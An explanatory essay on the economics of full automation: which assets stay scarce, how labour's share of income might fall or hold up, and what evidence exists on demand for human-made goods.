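# Full automation of human labour: which assets stay scarce, who would own them and how they could be protected

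## What full automation means and how income is divided today

Full automation means that machines can do every task people are now paid to do. No economy has reached it. Economists study it because most households live on what they earn by working, and if machines could do all the work, a household's income would depend far more on what it owned. The subject covers economic growth theory, tax, politics and defence, because it matters which assets would still earn income, who would own them and whether anyone could take them away.

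### Capability, cost and use

Arguments about automation often confuse three claims: that a machine can do a task, that it can do the task for less than a person would charge, and that someone has put it to work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) defines transformative AI as AI that would let machines outperform people at every kind of paid work without human help and "thereby, if implemented, fully automate human labor". The words "if implemented" allow for an economy in which machines could do everything but people still do much of the work.

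Cost is one reason people might keep doing work that machines can do. Suppose a robot can clean a hotel room as well as a cleaner does. If the robot costs forty dollars an hour to run and the cleaner earns fifteen, the hotel keeps the cleaner. Robots may get cheaper, but people may also accept lower pay rather than lose the work. And while chips are scarce, their owners will rent them out for the most profitable jobs, leaving people many tasks that the same chips could do.

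Even a cheap and capable machine may stand idle for years because a firm first has to reorganise its work around it. Growiec and colleagues count this reorganisation, and the investment it requires, among the likely reasons why AI has had disappointing economic effects outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing. They also point to the "J-curve", the tendency of productivity to dip after a new technology arrives and rise only later.

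Full automation depends only on what machines can do, so it could arrive well before jobs disappear. The related term artificial general intelligence (AGI), in its economic sense, means AI that can do all economically valuable work, given suitable machines to act through and enough compute (the computing capacity that chips in data centres supply). Some researchers use AGI more loosely, for AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and several of them have argued that such AI already exists. An economy with only this looser kind of AGI would still need people for manual work such as plumbing. Growiec and colleagues think manual work may take longer to automate than cognitive work, in which case manual workers might gain for a time at the expense of office workers.

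The definition of full automation is a poor fit for work that people value partly because a human does it. A concert audience, for example, pays partly because people are playing. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell calls such things human-intrinsic goods, and suggests that because of them we might rule out the full automation of labour "from first principles", since no robot can supply a human performer. This argument does not show how much people would spend on human performers once everything else was cheap.

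### Capital and scarcity

Economists divide the inputs to production into labour and capital, which is everything productive other than human labour. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the example of the chair and scissors in a barber's shop. Suppose the shop has 100 dollars left from a morning's haircuts after paying for shampoo and electricity. If the barbers get 60 dollars, the labour share is 60 per cent. The other 40 per cent, the capital share, goes to whoever owns the chairs and the premises.

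For a whole economy, the labour share is *wL/Y*, where *w* is hourly pay, *L* is total hours worked and *Y* is total income, which equals total output. The labour share is therefore hourly pay divided by output per hour, *w/(Y/L)*. It falls whenever output per hour grows faster than hourly pay, even if everyone's pay rises.

Some capital, such as a barber's scissors or computer chips, is accumulable, meaning that investment can multiply it. Other assets are fixed, including most land, because no amount of saving will produce a second corner site opposite the station. Everyone has exactly one brain, as Growiec and colleagues observe, so nobody can accumulate labour and leave it to their heirs as a rich family can with capital. When an economy pays mainly for work, most of its income therefore goes to people for something that almost everyone has and nobody can accumulate.

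A scarcity rent is the income an asset earns because its supply cannot expand to meet demand. Trammell imagines a small group of people who own all the oases in a desert and live well by selling water. Suppose they have ten wells that earn 100 dollars a day each, or 1,000 dollars in all. If they dig ten more and the price of water drops by 60 per cent, each well earns 40 dollars and their total income falls to 800 dollars, even though they sell twice as much water. If the price drops by only 20 per cent, their total income rises to 1,600 dollars. Whether the owners gain from adding wells depends on how sharply the price falls as supply grows, and the same is true for any asset that can be accumulated, including chips. New supply cannot reduce the income from an asset whose quantity is fixed, but a fall in demand can.

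### How income has been divided

According to Trammell, the capital share in the developed world has historically ranged from 20 to 40 per cent, leaving 60 to 80 per cent for labour. The usual rule of thumb for the United States is a labour share of 60 per cent. Brian Scheid (2026), writing for S&P Global, reports that the US labour share averaged 62.4 per cent in the 1980s.

Economists long found the steadiness of these figures strange. John Maynard Keynes called it "a bit of a miracle" in 1939. Equipment per worker had multiplied, whole populations had left farms for factories, and the formula *wL/Y* gives no reason for the ratio to stay constant. The standard explanation is that capital and labour are each more useful when combined with the other. Hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, and workers' labour gains value when hammers are plentiful. Accumulating capital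 therefore lowers the return on each unit of it and raises wages, while new techniques, most of which save labour, have the opposite effect. Trammell compares the result to spending on left and right shoes, which stays in proportion because people use them in pairs. The French economist Thomas Piketty disagreed, arguing that capital has been a good substitute for labour for centuries and that the steady shares were something of a coincidence. If the standard explanation is right, the past stability offers no reassurance about an economy in which capital can produce without labour.

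Labour's share of income in the American nonfarm business sector was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). At the start of 2000 it was 63.9 per cent, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026). Small quarterly movements mean little because the estimates are revised. The bureau first estimated the share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.9 per cent, as GDN Online reported, and later revised it to 52.8. The fall of eleven points since 2000 is far larger than that revision.

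The labour share can fall without a collapse in pay or employment, as it did over the past year. Over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose 2.4 per cent and hourly pay, after consumer price inflation, rose 0.7 per cent. That gap of 1.7 points is close to the 1.6 per cent annual fall in the labour share reported in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a Federal Reserve data page, from preliminary figures. The two need not match exactly, because consumer prices and the prices of what firms sell can diverge. Total hours worked rose 0.2 per cent, and profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 per cent.

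Other measures give different levels. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports from Commerce Department data that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The share is on course to be below half for the whole of 2026, for the first time since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out the self-employed. A plumber who owns her van earns partly a wage and partly a return on the van, and statisticians have to estimate the split. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adds the wage part to its totals, as Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains.

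A more serious dispute is over which measure of income to use as the denominator. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Adam Michel measures labour's share of income net of taxes and depreciation, and finds it near its historical average of 69 per cent. He is arguing against new taxes on AI, but his accounting point is fair. Gross income includes the money firms spend replacing worn-out equipment, which makes nobody richer. Software and computers become outdated quickly, so as firms rely on them more, the gross labour share can fall without any gain to owners. But depreciation can hardly explain all of the past year's change, because profits are measured after depreciation and have risen sharply.

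The global labour share has fallen less sharply, by 1.6 percentage points between 2004 and 2024, according to ILO figures reported in Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*. This decline costs workers 2.4 trillion dollars a year. Over the same two decades, output per hour grew by 58 per cent and labour income by 53 per cent, according to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024).

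AI probably contributed little to this fall in the United States until very recently. By Scheid's figures, the labour share has averaged 55.5 per cent since the start of 2020, so most of the drop from 63.9 per cent happened before firms had capable AI. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the move of manufacturing overseas, and later to automation and potentially AI. There is some evidence of a direct effect in Europe, where research by Minniti and others (2025), cited by Growiec and colleagues, found that the development of AI lowers the labour share across regions.

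### Automation at the end of 2026, and forecasts

AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that the length of task AI can reliably perform had been doubling every seven months, a figure Growiec and colleagues cite. Use of AI in programming has grown as its capabilities have improved.

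The national statistics show much less, which fits the disappointing effects that Growiec and colleagues describe outside coding and a few other narrow uses. By contrast, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports a Stanford expert's judgement that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US output per hour has grown 2.3 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but the bureau's preliminary estimate for that quarter was 3.6 per cent, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence of a trend. In manufacturing, output per hour fell by 0.1 per cent over the year. An upturn may have begun, but growth so far is within the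 ordinary post-war range.

The usual source for a date on full automation is a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Trammell reports in his essay for Forethought that the median answer for the full automation of labour was soon after 2100. The survey is less reliable as a guide because the researchers answered in autumn 2023, before agents could do anything like a day's work, and because their answers varied widely with the wording. Respondents gave a median of 2116 for when machines would be able to carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, but 2047 for every *task*. These dates should be close together, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Both questions were also about when automation would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it.

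Extrapolating METR's trend gives a very different impression. Moving from tasks that take a person an eight-hour day to tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year is a 250-fold increase, or about eight doublings. At seven months per doubling, that would take less than five years. But this is a fragile conjecture. It assumes that the trend holds, and it covers only tasks that evaluators can set and score on a computer, so it does not indicate how soon anyone will build a robot that can rewire a house. Together, the survey and the trend leave a range of many decades, and neither is reliable enough to narrow it.

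### Income, power and secure claims

The economics of full automation bears most directly on who receives income, and ownership affects this only in proportion to what the asset earns. Trammell points out that two private firms grow 60 to 80 per cent of America's carrots, and that this adds almost nothing to inequality because carrots are a tiny part of the economy. Concentrated ownership of capital matters more when capital receives 40 per cent of income, and would matter even more if that share approached 100 per cent.

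Power can be distributed differently from income. Trammell adds that highly concentrated capital would bring a worrying concentration of political and military power even if the capital share stayed low. Income also doesn't always bring influence. A pensioner with an index fund receives dividends from a thousand companies without directing any of them, and an official who commands the police may own very little.

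Income from an asset also depends on whether the owner's claim is secure. The oasis owner can sell water only as long as other people accept that the well is his, or someone forces them to. A household could hold shares in every data centre in the world and receive nothing from them if no court would uphold its claim or no one would enforce the court's ruling. Growiec and colleagues also allow for the possibility that AI systems themselves will control part of the gains from growth. They remark that for a country's citizens this would be no different from foreigners owning the machines, because the income goes elsewhere in either case.

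## Wages and labour's share of income when machines can do all work

How much income would go to the owners of machines, and how much to people who work, depends on how easily machines can take the place of people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage by which firms raise capital per worker when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to capital. The standard formula that treats σ as a fixed number is the constant-elasticity production function:

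*Y = (aKʳ + bLʳ)¹ᐟʳ*, where *r = 1 − 1/σ*

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, and *a* and *b* are constants that reflect how much each input contributes. If firms compete, they pay each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, and the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is *(a/b)(K/L)ʳ*. When σ is below 1, economists call capital and labour gross complements. In this case *r* is negative, so the ratio falls and labour's share rises as capital per worker grows. When σ is above 1, capital and labour are gross substitutes, and more capital per worker lowers labour's share.

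Suppose labour starts with 60 per cent of income and capital per worker rises tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1, so the ratio of capital's income to labour's drops to a tenth of its old value. At an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5, and the ratio rises by the square root of ten. The results are far apart:

| Elasticity | Labour's share | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94 per cent | 1.6 times as high | 2.4 times as high |
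| 1 | 60 per cent | 2.5 times as high | 2.5 times as high |
| 2 | 32 per cent | 3.5 times as high | 1.9 times as high |

The wage rises in every row, even where labour's share almost halves. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) fits the same function to data from several countries and finds that wages can rise while labour's share falls.

### Complements so far

Most of the evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below 1. Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy*, pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and estimated a long-run value between 0.45 and 0.87. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. Their average was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for weaknesses of method and publication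 bias. Both teams reject a value of 1.

Piketty thinks capital has been a good substitute for labour for centuries. His evidence is that in the middle of the twentieth century, Britain and France had less capital relative to output than before or since, and capital's share of income dipped. If capital and labour were complements, the scarcity of capital should have raised its share. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who allowed for depreciation and changing prices and left out housing. He found that the capital stock and capital's share moved in opposite directions, as they should if capital and labour are complements. Piketty's view also fits poorly with the roughly steady growth of the leading economies. If machines could already stand in for workers, investment alone could have sustained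 growth, and each new technology could have sped it up permanently.

I find no comparable body of evidence for Piketty's view, but the elasticity estimates are a poor guide to full automation because they summarise what past machines could do. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) adds that the elasticity may not be a stable number, because "capital" covers such different things.

The recent fall in America's labour share shows the difficulty, because with an elasticity below 1, more capital per worker should have raised the share. One explanation is that machines took over new tasks, which amounts to a change in *a* and *b*. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model automation this way, using two constants that depend on the fraction of tasks that machines can do. As that fraction approaches 1, labour stops being necessary, however complementary the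 tasks are.

### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models the consequences of full automation under two assumptions. The first is that, for every kind of work, some finite amount of compute could replace a person doing it. The second is that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council for the AI company Anthropic.

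He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand or become ever more expensive if the economy is to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows, without becoming ever more expensive. He suggests hospitality, design, crafts and possibly academic economics as examples.

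All bottleneck work is eventually automated. If people alone did a bottleneck task, its supply would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and its price would rise until diverting compute to it became profitable.

Suppose ten people run a takeaway where each meal takes an hour of cooking and an hour of delivery. Without machines, five cook and five deliver, so they make five meals an hour and each person earns half a meal. Now suppose machines can cook, using one unit of compute per meal, and 1,000 units are available each hour. All ten people switch to delivery, and output doubles to ten meals an hour. Compute is so plentiful that it is free, so each person's hourly wage doubles to a whole meal.

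Finally, the engineers automate delivery, at four units of compute per meal, so a meal made entirely by machines takes five units. A person who delivers for an hour saves four units, enough to make four-fifths of a meal, and nobody will pay more than that for the hour. Together the ten people save 40 units, so output is (1,000 + 40)/5, or 208 meals, of which they earn eight. Extra compute was useless before this step without more people to deliver, but now every five extra units make another meal even if nobody works.

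Restrepo proves that the same thing happens under very general conditions. If all work is bottleneck work, output ends up as

*Y = A(Q + H)*

where *Q* is the compute in machines, *H* is the compute that it would take to replace all human work, and *A* is the output from one unit of compute. Each person earns *A* times the compute needed to replace them, and labour's share is *H/(Q + H)*. Suppose *H* is 100. With 100 units of machine compute, labour's share is 50 per cent. With 900 it is 10 per cent, and with 9,900 it is 1 per cent. Output is fifty times as high in the last case as in the first, and the wage hasn't moved.

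Wages are limited in supplementary work too. People may keep some of it permanently, but they will earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise someone would replace them.

The estimates below are too rough to date the collapse of labour's share to within decades. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. (*A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives 10¹⁸ for all brains combined, which would mean that computers had overtaken humanity long ago.) Eight billion brains would therefore have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of all those machines, so compute would have to double 16 to 23 times before the formula gave labour only half of income. But the estimate for computers dates from 2023, and software may need far less computation than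 a brain does. Korinek and Suh point out that a computer does a sum in one operation, while a brain probably uses the equivalent of billions.

The flat wage also depends on technology not improving. In an extension of the model, Restrepo lets compute also do scientific research, which raises the output from every unit of compute and therefore the wage. If compute grew by 20 per cent a year and research made each unit 10 per cent more productive, wages would rise by 10 per cent a year and output by about 30 per cent. Workers would become rich by today's standards, but their share of income would still fall towards zero.

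Restrepo also argues that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than they did before any automation. In principle, a few of them could move to a zone without AI and work in the old way for the old wage. If pay outside had fallen below that wage, moving people into the zone would raise total output, and in an efficient economy someone would already have done it.

However, he starts from an economy with no compute. In the takeaway example, people earn more after full automation than they did without machines, but less than when machines could only cook. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this objection more generally in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo. They note that today's economy is already partly automated, and consider a gain to workers from that starting point "much less assured". They add that wages have tended to fall when automation took over the most expert parts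 of a job.

### Comparative advantage

People who expect human work to keep its value usually appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *AGI will not make labor worthless* applies it to AI. A highly skilled person might outperform everyone on an assembly line, but cannot work there and teach at a university at the same time. Likewise, an AI system doing one job uses compute that could have done another.

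In Restrepo's model, comparative advantage keeps the wage above zero because an hour of human work frees some chips for other uses. Restrepo explains that it does not also imply, as some people think, that humans would specialise in certain tasks and that the price of those tasks would rise as the machine economy grew. In the classic example by the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, two countries trade two goods, and only one country has to specialise. If one country is much larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set the price of each. A village that sells eggs to a large country is paid what eggs cost to produce in that country, however much richer the country becomes.

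Comparative advantage doesn't set a minimum for wages. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that the principle can hold even when wages are too low to buy food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares workers to horses, which people still keep, largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

Trammell argues in an essay on full automation and wages that electricity which can do a day's work becomes about as valuable as a day's work. People often conclude wrongly that if a robot can do a person's job with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, the person's wage must fall to today's price of a kilowatt-hour. The owners of power stations would grow rich, but the worker need not lose anything.

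He compares the arrival of robots to a rise in population. If the number of workers doubles and investors double the number of tools, each worker is as productive as before. Wages might even rise if robots are so expensive to build that most new investment goes into tools that people can also use. But the comparison assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling the number of workers and tools doubles output.

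### A shared fixed input

Land is the obvious reason returns might not be constant. Doubling workers and tools does not double the land, so each worker, human or machine, has less land to work with.

Korinek and Suh add a fixed input to their model. Once people and machines are interchangeable, output is

*Y = A(K + L)¹⁻ˢMˢ*

where *K + L* is the total number of workers of both kinds, *M* is the fixed input and *s* is its share of income. The wage is then proportional to *A/(K + L)ˢ*. Suppose the total number of workers rises a thousandfold with no other progress. If the fixed input's share is 5 per cent, the wage falls by about 29 per cent. If the share is 20 per cent, the wage falls by about 75 per cent.

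Better technology could make up for this. To keep the wage from falling, *A* would have to rise by 41 per cent with the smaller share and quadruple with the larger. Over twenty years, that is growth of 1.7 or 7.2 per cent a year. American output per hour has grown at 2.2 per cent a year since the war, so ordinary progress might be enough with the smaller share but would be far too slow with the larger.

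Trammell notes that natural resources receive a fairly small share of income today, and concludes that constant returns are a reasonable approximation as long as the economy doesn't move too far from its current state. A thousandfold increase in workers would move it very far. The formula also holds the fixed input's share of income constant, but that share would rise as land or rare minerals became scarcer if other inputs were poor substitutes for them.

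Restrepo acknowledges that his argument about the zone without AI also fails if an input is fixed. People in the zone would need land and would have to outbid the machine economy for it. He expects the damage to be limited because AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it did not, he adds, wages and rents combined would still rise, though this would not necessarily help someone who owns no land. Thompson and colleagues are more doubtful, and say that the model's results hold only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

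Epoch AI takes the argument furthest, suggesting that wages could fall below subsistence. Technology might outpace the effects of scarcity for many years, but it cannot improve for ever. Growth of only 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, each additional machine lowers wages. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages stopped falling at subsistence because hungry populations shrank. Machines need only electricity and repairs, so their numbers could keep growing after wages had dropped below what a person needs to eat. The article puts the chance of this at about one in three within twenty years and two in three within a hundred, though these odds are the writer's guess rather than the result of a model.

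Wages can fall even when no input is in fixed supply, if investors move their money from workers' tools to machines. Trammell imagines an economy with two sectors, one that uses only machines and one in which people work with tools. If the machines in the first sector become more productive, investors will put money into tools only when tools earn an equally high return, so workers end up with fewer tools. If tools receive a third of the income in the human sector, a fourfold rise in the return on machines halves the wage, unless the technology that helps people also improves. I think this effect deserves more attention than it gets, because it needs no shortage of land and could begin as soon as machines offered a better return than equipping workers.

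### The speed of automation

Wages also depend on how quickly automation happens. In Korinek and Suh's main model, the economy needs a range of tasks, which people and machines divide between them. Automating a task increases output, which tends to raise wages, but it also pushes workers into the remaining tasks, which tends to lower them. If capital accumulates fast enough, labour stays scarce. If automation outpaces capital accumulation, people compete directly with machines, and the wage falls to what a machine earns. This can happen well before full automation. In one example, with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then fall by about 85 per cent.

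Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In "business as usual", the fraction of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1 per cent a year, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages nearly keep up. If full automation arrives after twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the twenty years are over, while output growth climbs to 18 per cent a year. If it arrives after five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth scenario, a burst of rapid automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse here too, but they recover from around the ninth year, when there is enough capital to make labour scarce again.

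The dates are assumptions taken from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. With the model's parameters, wages collapse to a little over a third of their starting level, but this figure deserves little weight. Trammell calls Korinek and Suh's calculation of where wages would settle "misguided", because an equally reasonable way of modelling the move from today's economy to perfect substitution could give almost any answer. The order of events is more informative. Labour could stop being scarce while some tasks could still be done only by people, and could become scarce again if automation then slowed.

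Workers fare worse if production also depends on an input in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh give such an input a 10 per cent share of income in their model, wages peak after about ten years, even in the business-as-usual scenario.

Restrepo also finds that what happens to wages on the way to full automation depends largely on what limits it. If the limit is compute, firms automate gradually and total wages rise. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Pay in that line of work can then drop suddenly, while people whose skills machines still lack earn a large premium. Lichtenberg sees something like this premium in the building trades in 2026, where workers on data centre projects earn about 81,800 dollars a year on average, roughly 32 per cent more than on other sites. An ordinary construction boom would also raise their pay, so this is at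 best weak evidence of which path the economy is on.

Thompson and colleagues question whether compute will keep growing. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. If machines get cheaper too slowly, investors might stop adding compute while people are still cheaper for many tasks. In the example with 100 units of human work, labour's share would stay at 10 per cent if machine compute stopped growing at 900 units.

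However, the processor figures are old and describe general-purpose chips. Thompson and colleagues report that between 2014 and 2023, better algorithms improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, while more efficient hardware provided a 45-fold gain. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to replace a worker, so they lower labour's share even if nobody builds another chip. In Restrepo's model, they also lower the wage unless each unit of compute becomes more valuable at the same time.

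### Can total labour income fall to zero?

In Restrepo's model, people keep earning something for as long as they work. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in an October draft titled *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, find that labour income could instead go to zero. They treat AI workers as a third input alongside people and physical capital. Near full automation, total labour income is roughly the fraction of tasks that still need people, multiplied by the boost that AI gives people in those tasks and by a term for the growth of the other inputs. Labour income goes to zero if the cumulative decline in the fraction of human tasks exceeds the cumulative growth of the other two factors by a margin that grows without limit.

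Suppose the number of tasks that need people halves every five years, a decline of about 13 per cent a year. If AI assistance and new capital together raise earnings per remaining task by 10 per cent a year, total labour income falls by about 4 per cent a year and halves about every sixteen years. If they raise earnings per task by 15 per cent or more, total labour income never collapses. A few bad years don't determine whether it collapses, because that depends on the cumulative change.

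Adding AI workers can raise or lower labour income, because they compete with people but also increase the output that people can contribute to. Edhan and Hellman show that, with physical capital held fixed, additional AI workers reduce labour income only if the elasticity of substitution between people and AI is above 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income. This threshold is about 3 if capital's share is about a third. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives the same threshold for the wage and a threshold of 1 for labour's share. At an elasticity between 1 and 3, more AI therefore lowers labour's share but raises the wage. Under full automation in the strict sense, AI is a perfect substitute for people, so the elasticity is far above both thresholds.

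Edhan and Hellman also find that the surviving jobs might pay well. Near full automation, the number of jobs that still need a person shrinks at the same rate as the number of human tasks, so income per surviving job can hold steady or rise while total labour income disappears. But they note that if as many people want work as before, income per person still goes to zero.

Edhan and Hellman disagree with Restrepo about the floor under wages because they assume different things about what people can do after automation. Restrepo assumes a person can still do any automated task and earn the value of the compute saved. In Edhan and Hellman's model, people contribute only through the tasks that still need them, so when those run out they have no labour to sell. Either assumption could hold in real workplaces. A person can still write a report that an AI system could have written, and save some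 compute by doing so. But a warehouse designed for robots may have no aisles wide enough for a person to walk down, in which case there would be no floor under wages for work there.

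## Whether demand for human-made goods and services keeps labour scarce

Restrepo's result that labour's share falls towards zero assumes that compute could replace a person in every kind of work. Human-intrinsic goods, such as live concerts, break that assumption. If people spend enough on them, labour could stay scarce and well paid even if machines can do everything else.

### The relational sector

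*What will be scarce?*, an April 2026 essay by Alex Imas, makes the most developed case that demand for human-made goods and services keeps labour scarce. Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind and teaches at the University of Chicago, uses "relational sector" for work in which human involvement is part of what the customer is buying. He includes nurses, teachers, therapists and hotel staff as well as performers and craftspeople. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

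A relational job can be mostly automated. Software might fill in a doctor's insurance forms, read the scan and choose the treatment, leaving the doctor only to explain the diagnosis and comfort the patient. If patients would pay more for a doctor to do this than for a machine to do it, Imas counts the job as relational.

Imas argues that when automation lowers prices, the same income buys more, and people spend the gain on some things more than others. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do now, because people can eat only so much and spent their gains on other things. He expects the next gains to go disproportionately to human services. Those services would also become more expensive relative to machine-made goods, which would raise their share of spending further as long as customers did not cut back too much.

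Imas bases the claim that rising incomes matter more than changing prices on *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2020). The paper uses data on employment in 39 countries since the Second World War, and on household spending in the United States and India, to explain why workers moved between farming, manufacturing and services. Income effects account for over 73 per cent of the movement within countries that its model predicts. (Imas quotes an earlier estimate of over 75 per cent.) This figure is cautious in one respect, because it counts any overlap between the two causes towards prices. Price changes alone account for 27 per cent of the predicted shift between manufacturing and services, and the 73 per cent is the remainder. But the model captures only part of the move into services, since the variance of its predictions is 57 per cent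 of the variance of the actual ratio of service jobs to manufacturing jobs.

In the American data, a household that spends 10 per cent more in total, at unchanged prices, buys about 12 per cent more services and 4 per cent more farm goods. The increase in services is smaller where services already take up more of the budget. For the year 2000, Comin and colleagues estimate that the same rise in spending increases purchases of services by 12.9 per cent in Tanzania and 10.4 per cent in the Netherlands.

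A more serious problem for Imas is that "services" include streaming subscriptions and cloud storage, so a shift in spending from potatoes to services does not show that anyone wants a person to provide them. Imas has more direct evidence from the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on things that take a lot of labour to produce. In a 2022 government survey, the top fifth of households by income spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the ratio was higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. But these figures come from a time when only people could do the work, so a family that hired a tutor may have wanted the teaching and not cared whether a person provided it.

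### What people pay for exclusivity and for human work

Imas thinks demand for relational goods is hard to satisfy because part of it is a desire to have what others want and cannot get. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested for this desire in four experiments. In the simplest, 118 people could buy a T-shirt designed for the laboratory. Each wrote down the most they would pay, and a randomly drawn price decided whether they bought it, so nobody could gain by bidding less than the shirt was worth to them. In some sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar a few people from buying. The median offer was $5 in those sessions and $2.50 in the others.

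The doubling is specific to that experiment. When 100 people online bid for a print of a painting, the prospect that 40 of them would be barred raised the median bid from 4 dollars to 6. In another online experiment with 446 bidders, offers rose with the number of people who might be shut out, but not when bidders knew that those people wanted the print no more than they did. Bidders seem to have paid more because other people wanted the print and could not have it, rather than simply because it was rare.

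Exclusivity does not require human labour. A firm could have robots sew ten handbags and then make no more. Imas connects exclusivity with human work by citing a newer experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints that the experimenters described as involving more or less AI. Making the print one of a kind, rather than one of many, added 44 per cent to the value of human-made work and 21 per cent to the value of AI-made work. Imas infers that people regard anything AI makes as reproducible, however few copies exist.

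The size of this effect is uncertain. In Dwarkesh Patel's transcript of a June 2026 discussion with Imas and Trammell, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas describes an experiment of the same kind, comparing a single print with a run of 500. He says the number of copies made no difference to the value of the AI print. Either result gives human work an advantage, but if the gain of 21 per cent is right, machine-made goods can be exclusive too.

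Other research on art relies more on what people say. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* (2023) reported that people valued work most when it was labelled as human-made, less when it was labelled as a collaboration with AI, and least when it was labelled as AI-made. ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) describes a similar preference.

Stated preferences do not always carry over to spending. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson had 654 people assess a short story labelled as human- or AI-written, then measured how much money and work they would give to read the ending. Readers rated the story lower if they thought AI had written it, but they offered as much to read the ending and spent as long on it. Almost 40 per cent said afterwards that they would have paid less for an AI story, according to Stuff (2025). Perhaps people who buy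 prints want an object that connects them to the artist, while people who read stories mainly want to know what happens. If so, the human premium applies to a narrower range of goods than Imas's list of occupations suggests.

He also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, concluded that this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive said ceramic cups and handwritten notes had persuaded customers to stay. However, this is one company's judgement about today's machines, and the same change included comfortable chairs.

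### How abundance could raise labour's share

Trammell, who doubts that labour will keep its share, nevertheless gives the clearest account of how it might. In his Forethought essay he imagines that everyone's satisfaction is

*u = 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ)*

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and *L* is the quantity of human-intrinsic ones. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human ones at most 1, so this is a mild taste for human work, and people can live well without it.

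Prices in a competitive market are proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit brings. That is *10e⁻ᴷ* for machine-made goods and *e⁻ᴸ* for human ones, and multiplying each by its quantity gives relative spending. Suppose *L* stays at 1, because there are only so many people and hours, while machines multiply:

| *K* | Spending on machine-made goods | Spending on human goods | Labour's share |
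|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9 per cent |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52 per cent |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99 per cent |

Between the last two rows, the quantity of machine-made goods doubles but their price falls by a factor of nearly 150, so the machines' owners have more to sell but it is worth less in total. In the example, this happens because people have had enough of machine-made goods, not because they have grown fonder of human company. Replacing the first term with any steadily flattening curve that levels off at a ceiling gives the same long-run result.

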